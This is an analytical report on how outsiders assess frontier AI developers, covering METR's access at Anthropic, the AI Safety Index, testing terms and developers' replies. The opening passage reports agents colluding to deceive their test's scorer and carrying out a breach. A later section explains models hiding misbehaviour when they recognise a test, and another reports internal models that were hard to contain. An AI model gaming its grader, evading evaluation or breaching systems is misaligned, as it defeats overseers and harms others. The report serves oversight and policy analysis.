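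A very low rate of cheating by single agents may therefore offer little protection. If each of 100 agents has an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, there is a 55% chance that at least one will, and the others may then copy it. Something like this may have happened in July, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the program that scored their test. Agents from that test carried out the Hugging Face breach.

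## Can outsiders check what developers say about their most capable models?

Outsiders can check some of what developers say, but how much depends on the access developers give them. Researchers who work from public documents, such as SaferAI's, can judge whether a company's argument is detailed and consistent, but can't see what the company left out. A reviewer with inside access can compare the argument with unpublished evidence. METR did this at Anthropic in autumn 2026 and suggested that the company's public description of its speed-up was less informative than it could have been.

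### What inside access means

Developers can give outside testers different levels of access to a model. A tester who uses the ordinary interface tests the model and its safety filters together. If the model doesn't explain how to make a toxin, the tester can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge. Developers can also switch the filters off, or provide a "helpful-only" version that they haven't trained to refuse harmful requests. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI and Meta gave some outside testers helpful-only access before releasing their latest flagship models, while Google DeepMind offered, at most, a version without the filters. None of the three gave testers direct access to the model's weights or internal activity, which interpretability researchers need.

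Outsiders can't verify claims about the company just by testing a model, though. To check a developer's claim that AI has barely sped up its research, an outsider needs internal data, such as figures on computing power and staff numbers, and conversations with employees who can explain the data. If the claim concerns the company's strongest model, the outsider may also need access to a model that isn't publicly available.

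METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports with varying access since 2025. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work.

The May 2026 review is the best example of what this kind of reading can achieve. Anthropic had argued in February that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, and had cited a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) found the survey to be weak evidence because it had a small sample, coarse answer options and questionable framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument dealt with full automation, although AI could speed up research a lot before it could do all of the work.

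METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. A scorecard would probably miss a problem like this, and a company might even score higher for having run a survey.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November assessment went much further. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They saw results for unreleased models, but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to the models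 themselves.

The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that this score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This means that Anthropic made about two years of progress, at its old pace, in one year.

The estimate is quite uncertain.

| Way of estimating | Pace compared with March 2024–October 2025 |
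|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

METR gives two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when other developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. All the figures concern well-specified tasks with answers that are easy to check, so they may not carry over to messier work. Anthropic's models also score so high on many of the benchmarks that there is little room left to measure improvement.

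METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. AI can't yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

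Inside access made a real difference here. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of internal models make it hard to argue that there was one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Someone who plots only the released models can still argue this. He also mentions that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But the public did have some information, because Anthropic had put the figure at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 about six weeks earlier.

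### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could only list what was missing, which included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

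If Anthropic has found ways to make AI research much faster, publishing them would probably speed up the race that worries it. That is a better reason for redacting them than ordinary commercial secrecy. But the redactions also protect its lead over competitors, and readers can't tell how much each motive mattered. To judge whether the acceleration will continue, an outsider would most want to see details of bottlenecks.

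Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it too. Publishing everything might therefore have improved the debate without settling it.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered. This is a valuable safeguard because readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. In METR's report on four developers earlier in the year, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except in cases METR pointed out.

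Anthropic's power to drop topics from METR's assessment may be a more worrying limit on METR's independence than the redactions. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR hadn't reached any conclusion on this, so there is no sign that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. But a company that can drop a topic can keep unfavorable findings out of a report without redacting anything.

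Bot Mutiny also reports that one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledges that criticizing redactions could cause it to lose future access to companies. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but donors can't give it access to Anthropic's data.

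### What Anthropic said in August and November

Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August risk report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products and internal systems.

The private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

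The public wording accurately described the central estimate, but it would have been equally accurate if the estimate had been 1.2, and it didn't show that the company was so close to the threshold. Only someone who had read both versions could have noticed this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

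METR published both documents on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for automated research. The statement appeared in its amended S-1, the document that American regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. Anthropic said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR's findings may not have caused the announcement, since Anthropic had been discussing the acceleration since at least September.

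Anthropic's policy allows it to count either observed or expected progress, so the same safeguards should follow in both cases, but the choice affects what outsiders can check. They could compare a claim about observed progress with the company's records. A claim about expected progress depends on forecasts, and Anthropic had details of forecasts, among other things, removed from METR's report. By relying on expectations, Anthropic also avoided conceding that it had passed the threshold earlier. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't on the team, thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had already crossed it.

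The disagreement is partly about what to compare. METR's main figure compares Anthropic's current pace with its past pace, but the company's threshold also involves the pace it would have expected without much help from AI. Suppose the pace has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the pace has tripled instead, it would be 1.4 without AI, and AI makes progress about 2.1 times as fast. This rough calculation assumes the effects add together, but it shows that METR's range of uncertainty includes both answers.

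### Who tests models before release, and on what terms

METR's work at Anthropic is unusual. Most outside checking consists of short tests before a model's release, and the Index panel had serious doubts about how independent these tests are.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay outside testers. OpenAI offers payment to all of them, though some decline. It reported no financial ties to METR or to the British and American government testers, apart from free use of its models. Both companies say that payment never depends on the results, but a firm that depends on such contracts still has a reason to please the developer. The Institute found no statement of Anthropic's or Meta's financial ties to the testers of their flagship models.

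| Developer and model | Outside testers | What the testers may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AI Security Institute | Their own findings, after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, two government institutes | Pre-release findings only with approval; later tests freely |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | The company publishes its own summary |
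| Meta, Muse Spark | Eight organizations, including Apollo Research and Deloitte | Not stated |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have the final say on what their model documentation includes. OpenAI lets testers check its summaries for factual errors, but an accurate summary can still leave out the most alarming result. Z.ai told the Institute that it had commissioned no outside tests. The other four developers had published no details of any outside tests.

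The testers also have little time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both said the longest continuous access they gave anyone was between two and three weeks. OpenAI's outside tests finished only after "some period of broad internal use", when many of its teams were already using the model for normal work. The model might therefore have done harm inside the company before the testers reported. The Institute told OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before that use begins.

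OpenAI and Meta both disclosed this timing in the Institute's survey, although the Institute's text calls OpenAI the only company to do so. Meta said it completed its tests before broad internal use. OpenAI still deserves credit for answering a question that Anthropic and Google DeepMind left blank.

Outsiders can also review the tests that a company ran itself, which is different from testing the model themselves. The Institute marked this kind of review "Not Mentioned" for all nine developers on its grading sheet. That seems a little harsh on Anthropic, because METR had reviewed all or part of three of its reports by then, though those reviews concerned older models and the Institute was grading Opus 4.7.

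### When a model knows it is being tested

Even an independent tester can get the wrong answer if the model behaves differently in tests. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 20% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes nine tests out of ten, the testers will measure a rate of 2%. If its successor breaks the rules just as often in ordinary tasks but recognizes 99 tests out of 100, they will measure 0.2%, and the successor will look ten times as safe.

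More capable models tend to be better at recognizing tests, so the problem is worst for the models that matter most. Making tests more realistic helps for a while, but basing them on real work is more promising. OpenAI, for example, takes records of its coding agents' internal use and has a new model redo parts of them with simulated tools. Outsiders can do the same only if the company shares its records, which may contain confidential code and private messages. Besides letting outsiders check a company's paperwork, inside access may therefore be the only way for them to find out how a model behaves when it has no reason to suspect a test.

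Replaying tasks from ordinary use doesn't completely solve the problem, because a model might still recognize a replayed task, and a record of ordinary use can't show how the model would behave in a rare situation with much higher stakes.

### Models the public may never see

Assessments that depend on public releases can miss a company's most capable model. For instance, the Index assessed Anthropic's testing of Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic described as less capable than its Claude Mythos Preview.

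The gap may now be much larger. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. According to the article, the models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

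These are employees' views as told to journalists, and outsiders can't check them either. But if the employees are right, public scorecards may be based on the companies' safer models. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, which is surely correct. A company would probably use such a model for its own research, where it could affect the next generation of models and mistakes might be hardest to notice.

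Developers usually publish their test results when they release a model, so a company that withholds a model out of caution may tell the public less about it. Anthropic's pause on general releases, announced six days after the Axios report, makes regular reporting on internal models more important.

### What an audit could conclude

Accountants draw a weaker conclusion from a limited review than from a full audit. After a review, they say only that they found nothing to suggest the accounts are wrong. In an audit, they test records and confirm some of them with outsiders, then give an opinion that the accounts are fair.

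Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and his colleagues propose a similar scale for AI in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Their four "AI Assurance Levels" run from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

Such levels are useful when, for example, a developer says that AI has not yet doubled its rate of progress.

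| What the outsider can use | Closest example so far | What the outsider could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | The AI Safety Index | The company makes the claim and gives certain reasons |
| The company's full internal report | METR's May 2026 review | The reasons do or don't support the claim, if the facts are as stated |
| Internal data and interviews, within limits the company sets | METR's November 2026 assessment | The claim does or doesn't fit the records the company provided |
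| Records and staff of the outsider's own choosing, and the strongest models | METR's new "employee-like access" | The claim is probably accurate and nothing important is missing |
| Continuous access, with protection against false records | None | The claim holds even if the company tried to mislead |

Anthropic's new arrangement with METR could reach the fourth row. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) describes six METR staff with company hardware, workspace and nearly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis, which is a clear improvement on the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which Anthropic could have blocked. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and says it wants outsiders to understand its systems about as well as it does.

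But the company still decides whether to invite the evaluators back. People who work in its offices for months may also come to share its outlook, or want a job there. An auditor would be more independent if someone else appointed it and the company couldn't remove a question partway through the audit. Someone outside the company also needs to read the confidential findings. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could let legislators see information that isn't public.

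More access also gives attackers more people to target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But an evaluator that holds a developer's research secrets would be a much more attractive target and would need security close to the developer's own.

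Cotra raises a more basic objection, that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". An accountant can check a company's accounts because there are agreed rules for what they should contain. AI developers don't make standardized claims about risk that someone could clearly verify or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, so an auditor who certified that a risk was "very low" would mostly be endorsing a guess.

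This is a strong objection to certifying that a model is safe, but a weaker one to auditing facts. An auditor could already find out when a company began using a model internally, what its tests found, which results it left out of its public report, and how much computing power it uses for safety. Even the outside audits that Illinois will require from 2028 will check whether companies comply with the law's rules on safety frameworks, not whether their models are safe.

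## What do the assessments tell developers to do, and have they done it?

Assessors mostly ask developers to make firmer promises and to let outsiders enforce them. Developers have been fairly willing to disclose more, such as by publishing safety frameworks and answering questions. They have done much less to adopt measures that would stop their own executives from releasing a model.

### The main recommendations

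Most of the advice comes from the Future of Life Institute's Index, which lists recommendations for each company, and from SaferAI's study of safety frameworks, which suggests improvements on every criterion.

| Recommendation | Who makes it, and to whom | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable thresholds | Future of Life Institute to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta; Stelling and colleagues to all twelve companies they scored | Outsiders can see what evidence should trigger stronger safeguards, and notice if a company weakens them |
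| Binding promises to pause | Future of Life Institute to Anthropic and Google DeepMind; Stelling and colleagues to all twelve | If each company's promise depends on its competitors, all of them can lower their standards |
| A decision-maker whom nobody can overrule for commercial reasons | Future of Life Institute to OpenAI and Google DeepMind; Stelling and colleagues ask all twelve for a risk officer and board oversight | The people who judge the risk should not be the people who gain from a release |
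| Independent audit | Future of Life Institute to Google DeepMind and Meta; Stelling and colleagues to all twelve | Someone should check that the company does what it wrote |
| Assessment before internal use | Future of Life Institute to OpenAI | A model can do harm inside the company before the tests are finished |
| Whistleblower protection | Future of Life Institute, over three editions, to every developer except OpenAI and Mistral | Employees may be the first to notice a danger |
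| A plan for superintelligence | Future of Life Institute to all developers | Companies say they will build such systems soon |

The Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened their promises about pausing, but in its July 2026 recommendations it asked only Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse this.

The advice on decision-makers is the hardest to put into practice. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for having an executive risk officer and gave eight of the twelve companies zero, but they couldn't tell whether Anthropic's officer makes the decisions or challenges the people who make them. An officer who does both has to challenge their own decisions, which is a weak check.

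OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group scored 90% as an advisory committee, and the board committee that can reverse the leadership's decisions also scored 90%. However, the leadership can accept whatever risk remains and can decide without the group. Requiring the board committee's approval before a release might work better than only ending the leadership's power to override the group, because the group's members work for the leaders they would have to overrule.

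### What each developer has done

The next table compares the main advice since July 2025 with what each developer had done by December 2026. The Index's evidence stops at 3 June 2026, and no later survey covers all nine companies, so some recent changes may be missing.

| Developer | Main advice | What it had done | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publish its whistleblower policy; use more independent evaluators; restore its promise to pause | Published the policy; gave METR "employee-like access"; paused general releases of new advanced models, but didn't restore the promise | Future of Life Institute; *An update on independent evaluators*; Eadicicco |
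| OpenAI | Protect its nonprofit's powers; end the leadership's override; assess risks before internal use | Became a public benefit corporation; still had the override in June; began rewriting its framework in August | Future of Life Institute; Future of Life Institute; Constantin |
| Google DeepMind | Publish its whistleblower policy; say who can halt deployment; appoint a risk officer | Described the policy in the survey without publishing it; extended its framework to internal use, but left the authority to halt unclear | Future of Life Institute |
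| Meta | Answer the survey; publish its whistleblower policy; set up audits | Answered the survey; kept its main policy internal and began drafting rules for reports on AI risk; set up no audits | Future of Life Institute |
| xAI | Improve its draft framework; publish a whistleblower policy; tie thresholds to release decisions | Finished the framework, with a weaker commitment to outside testing; published no policy; stopped answering the survey | Stelling and colleagues; Future of Life Institute |
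| Mistral | Publish a framework; take existential safety seriously | Signed the EU Code of Practice; had published no framework when it first got this advice, in July 2026 | Future of Life Institute |
| Z.ai | Publish the framework it promised in Seoul; publish a whistleblower policy | Answered every survey; published neither document | Future of Life Institute |
| Alibaba Cloud | Publish a framework and a whistleblower policy; answer the survey | None of the three | Future of Life Institute |
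| DeepSeek | Fix its extreme vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards); publish a framework; answer the survey | Published no framework and didn't answer; staff spoke more openly about extreme risks | Future of Life Institute; Future of Life Institute |

The Institute described its July 2025 advice as examples of what companies could do with "relatively modest effort", so a lack of time or money is a weak excuse for the gaps. The Institute has also had to repeat some advice. In December 2025 it told OpenAI and Google DeepMind to lobby less against state laws on AI safety, and in July 2026 it told both to align their policy positions with their stated commitments.

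The advice to Chinese developers is less useful. In July 2026 the Institute gave Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek the same three recommendations, word for word, although Z.ai had answered every survey and DeepSeek had answered none. The Institute's view of Z.ai also seems to have changed. In December 2025 it praised the company for being willing to defer to outside authorities in an emergency. Seven months later it criticized all three companies for leaving their strategy to the government, which it called "complete passivity". A company can defer in an emergency and still set its own strategy, but the two assessments could leave Z.ai unsure how much deference the Institute wants.

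### Three recommendations across the editions

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers graded | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Full whistleblower policy published | No count | 1 (OpenAI) | 1 (OpenAI) | 2 (OpenAI, Anthropic) |
| Survey answered | 2 (xAI, Z.ai) | 3 (OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai) | 5 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Z.ai) | 5 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai) |
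| Safety framework published | 3 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind) | 5 (also Meta, and xAI in draft) | 5 | 5 |

In July 2025 the Institute told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish their whistleblower policies, as OpenAI had done. In December it gave similar advice to Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Of these seven companies, only Anthropic had published a full policy by June 2026.

The Future of Life Institute also scores the quality of the policies from 0 to 10, using 29 criteria drawn partly from international standards. Anthropic got 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, and no other company got more than 1.0. Google again got credit for details it had given only in the survey. Publishing a policy lets employees and outsiders hold the company to it, though it doesn't improve the policy itself.

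Even the best policies have large gaps. All nine companies got zero for checking for retaliation during the year after an investigation ends and for measuring whether their reporting systems work. Anthropic scored full marks for letting anonymous reporters and investigators write to each other, but zero for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, though Stelling and colleagues had credited it with an earlier promise that complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer could go to the board. If this gap is real, it is important because that officer helps decide whether to release a model.

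A decent policy on retaliation also doesn't guarantee that a company will treat people who speak out well. Meta got full marks for listing the kinds of retaliation it prohibits, but Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a memoir about the company, faces a $50,000 fine each time she breaches her non-disparagement agreement with it.

In the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's survey, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) answered the questions, OpenAI declined, and the other three companies only pointed to material they had already published. The institute's *Indicator FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) shows that OpenAI joined in July 2025. One reason may be that the survey had shrunk from 85 questions to 33. Length can't explain why Anthropic and Google DeepMind waited until December to join, since that version was no shorter, at 34 questions.

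In the Institute's press release for that edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) announced that five leading companies had taken part "for the first time". Five was a record, but only Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not taken part before.

All the growth has come from the six companies in the first edition. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, which the Institute added later, have never answered. Z.ai answered in 2026 but skipped the section on whistleblowing.

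All six companies in the first edition had promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework, but only three had done so by December 2024. Meta and xAI followed in February 2025, bringing the total to five, and it hasn't changed since.

Companies can also publish a framework and then make it vaguer. Stelling and colleagues note that an earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils with a role in safety decisions, while the next version referred only to an "appropriate governance function". This change moved the company away from what the Institute later asked it to do.

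### Did the grades cause the changes?

Some of the best-known improvements came before the Index's first edition in December 2024, so the Index can't have caused them. OpenAI published its whistleblower policy in October 2024, only after media reports had revealed its highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses. Staff had also resigned over safety and argued publicly with the company, and a "Right to Warn" campaign that June had called for stronger whistleblower rights. Anthropic gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024. Press exposure and staff pressure are much more likely causes of these changes.

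Meta and xAI published their safety frameworks in the month of the Paris AI summit, the deadline that the Seoul signatories had accepted. That deadline is a simpler explanation for their publishing than the first Index, which had earlier given both companies an F for safety frameworks. However, the deadline wasn't enough to make Z.ai publish a framework.

Since then, new laws have become a strong competing explanation. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues note that a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The Future of Life Institute itself says that companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

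It is harder to tell whether the Institute's advice led Anthropic to publish its whistleblower policy. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks and requires an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates for the person reporting, but the provisions the Institute cites don't require a company to publish its policy. The EU Code of Practice mentions publication as one example of a healthy risk culture, but Google has signed the Code and still hasn't published its policy. So the law probably explains why Anthropic needed a policy, and the Institute's advice may have helped persuade it to make the policy public.

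No law requires developers to answer the survey, so their participation is the clearest evidence that the Index has some influence. In December 2025 the Institute told Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek to take part, and by mid-2026 only Meta had. Reviewers noticed that Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI had changed after a reshuffle of its leadership, so the new leaders might have answered without being told to. xAI answered three times and then stopped. Its overall grade had never risen above a D, so it may have concluded that cooperating wasn't worthwhile.

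Following the recommendations directly raises a company's grade only slightly. In the first edition, a company that refused to engage with the survey lost one grade step in the transparency domain, or about 0.05 points overall. Anthropic's governance score rose from 2.82 to at least 3.0 in the edition after it published its policy. Even if the policy accounted for the entire rise, it added less than 0.1 to the company's overall score. The grades therefore give a company little reason to accept a burdensome limit on its own decisions.

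Detailed criticism doesn't seem to have changed the frameworks much either. SaferAI's total scores barely moved between July 2025 and the 2026 revision, though this is weak evidence because most companies didn't revise their frameworks in that period and so had no chance to improve. But Axios took the July 2026 Index as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

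Grades may still matter in ways that outsiders can't see, for instance by helping a safety team win an argument with management. Better evidence could come from three places:

- **Companies without a grade.** Microsoft and Amazon have published frameworks, but the Index doesn't cover them. If graded companies improved faster on things that no law requires, the grades would be a plausible cause. Microsoft already publishes annual statistics on whistleblowing, so companies clearly do some of this without a grade.
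- **Internal records.** Emails, board papers and dated drafts could show who proposed a change and why. A draft older than the recommendation would rule the recommendation out as the original cause.
- **An experiment.** Stelling and colleagues have 780 pairs of companies and criteria, with suggestions for improvement. An assessor could choose half of them at random and campaign only for those.

In such an experiment, law, press coverage and staff pressure should affect both halves about equally. Suppose that after a year the companies had adopted 47 (12%) of the 390 suggestions in the campaign and 23 (6%) of the other 390. If each decision were independent, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. But a company might adopt twenty suggestions in a single rewrite, so the assessor would need a larger gap or several years of data. The campaign would also have to leave out half of the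 suggestions for a while, which is a drawback if some of them are urgent.

### Prepare for superintelligence, or don't build it?

The Future of Life Institute tells companies to prepare better for superintelligence, and it also organized the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on building it. Someone can oppose a dangerous project and still want the people running it to take precautions, so the two positions are compatible, but they lead to very different standards for companies.

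In July 2025 the Institute asked every company for a first concrete plan, "however imperfect". Stuart Russell, who sits on the Index panel, asks for much more. Cumming quotes him as wanting proof that a company can keep the yearly risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, which Russell compares to the requirements for nuclear reactors. His figure is 10,000 times stricter than the American limit on the risk of reactor core damage that Engels and colleagues cite. That seems reasonable, because core damage is a far smaller disaster than losing control of superintelligence. But to show a rate that low with 95% confidence by testing alone, a company would need about 300 million independent trials without a failure, each equivalent to a year of operation. For now, Russell's standard amounts to a demand not to build superintelligence.

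A company could publish an imperfect plan, get a better grade and keep building what the Institute wants to ban. People who favour a ban might worry that the plan would make the project look more responsible than it is. The argument for asking for a plan anyway is that no ban exists and the companies are already at work. Binding rules on when to stop would satisfy both sides better than a research programme, because they would reduce the danger now and could have the same effect as a ban if the proof never came.

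Endorsing the ban can mean little in practice. Peng Zhang, the chief executive of Z.ai, is the only leader of a graded company who signed the October statement, yet Z.ai still develops advanced models and has no published plan for controlling superintelligence. Six employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI also signed, but none of those companies' leaders did.

The July 2026 recommendations to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mention neither a plan for superintelligence nor the alternative of not pursuing it, which the Institute had offered in December 2025. The Index also has no obvious way to reward a company that declined to build superintelligence. Under its selection rules, a company that stopped might eventually be dropped from the scorecard. The Institute could avoid this by grading such a company for as long as people use its models.

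## How have developers and critics answered the assessments?

Developers have rarely disputed their grades in public. Most have either given journalists general statements about their safety work or not responded. Critics outside the companies have raised harder questions, including whether an organization that campaigns against superintelligence should grade the companies trying to build it.

### What developers said

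Most of the public replies date from December 2025, when journalists asked companies about the third edition of the AI Safety Index. Kachwala (2025) collected answers for Reuters in *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows*, and The Independent published statements from OpenAI and Google in *‘Most harmful’ AI revealed in new safety study*. Mistral responded to the July 2026 edition through Axios.

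| Developer | Reply | Edition | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It shares its frameworks and research to advance industry standards, and works with independent experts on safeguards | December 2025 | Kachwala; The Independent |
| Google DeepMind | Its framework has protocols for finding severe risks before they appear, and it keeps innovating on safety "at pace with capabilities" | December 2025 | Kachwala; The Independent |
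| xAI | "Legacy media lies", apparently an automated response | December 2025 | Kachwala |
| Anthropic, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | No reply to Reuters | December 2025 | Kachwala |
| Mistral | The Index penalizes open models | July 2026 | Axios |

OpenAI and Google described their work, but neither identified a grade it considered wrong. The panel rejected Google's claim to be keeping pace with capabilities because it found no credible plan at any company for controlling far more capable systems. Of these companies, only Mistral objected to the method.

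Developers seem to have said little in public about the July 2025 edition or SaferAI's ratings, though they may have responded privately. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the Index survey was already influencing companies' internal discussions. He is not a neutral source, and outsiders can't check his claim.

The frankest answers came in the first edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), which reprints the survey responses of xAI and Zhipu AI, now Z.ai. Asked whether an internal body reviewed decisions to release models, xAI answered "Not E's style", presumably a reference to Elon Musk. On internal audit, an employee wrote, "I, Dan, look around and go to various random meetings". xAI had no safety team yet, although interviews were starting. It said testing for dangerous abilities during training did not apply, because its models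 weren't at the frontier.

Zhipu AI reported an information security team of 50 people, 48 of whom worked on controlling what its models could output. It answered at least eight questions with "Not convenient to disclose".

These answers are more useful than the later press statements because they show what the companies lacked. The introduction to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) invites companies to "showcase" their practices, but a company with little to showcase might prefer not to answer, since its answers would mostly give the panel reasons to mark it down. In 2026 the four companies that didn't answer, including xAI, were among the five with the lowest overall scores.

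### Should a campaigner give the grades?

The Future of Life Institute has campaigned on this subject for years. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. In its June *Statement* (2026), it recalled that letter and warned of "a runaway to superintelligence". Its home page lists the Index next to campaigns such as the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

The Institute also organized the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and until the public wants it. The Index's description leaves out the condition about public support. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the Statement, and *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) lists other signatories as different as Prince Harry and the former Trump aide Steve Bannon. One of the Index's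 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the Statement.

The organization grading AI developers on safety opposes building superintelligence, and it gives extra credit to developers that support a ban. Its assessors may be honest, but the organization has a reason to hope for bad results.

The conflict sharpened in November 2026, when Tegmark signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized the statement and published it the day before Anthropic's shares started trading. The same nonprofit supplies some of the benchmarks that the Index uses to grade current harms. Tegmark's view is compatible with the Index, since a company can rank first with a C+ and still be unsafe. But the Institute's staff will presumably collect evidence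 on Anthropic again, and they now work for a chair who has publicly judged the company unsafe.

The Future of Life Institute's main safeguard is that outside reviewers, rather than its staff, give the grades. The Institute says it chose the reviewers for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest", and that its staff applied the same search rules and standards of evidence to every company. It also publishes the evidence the reviewers saw, and it preferred companies' own documents to secondary reports.

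These safeguards make it hard for the Institute to tamper with a grade, but they have less effect on the outlook of the panel it selects. Axios pointed out that several reviewers share the Institute's concerns about advanced AI. In the Future of Life Institute's press release for the July 2025 edition, *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review*, Stuart Russell said companies were creating systems "over which we will inevitably lose control". A reviewer who believes that can hardly give a high grade to any company's plan for keeping control, whatever the plan contains.

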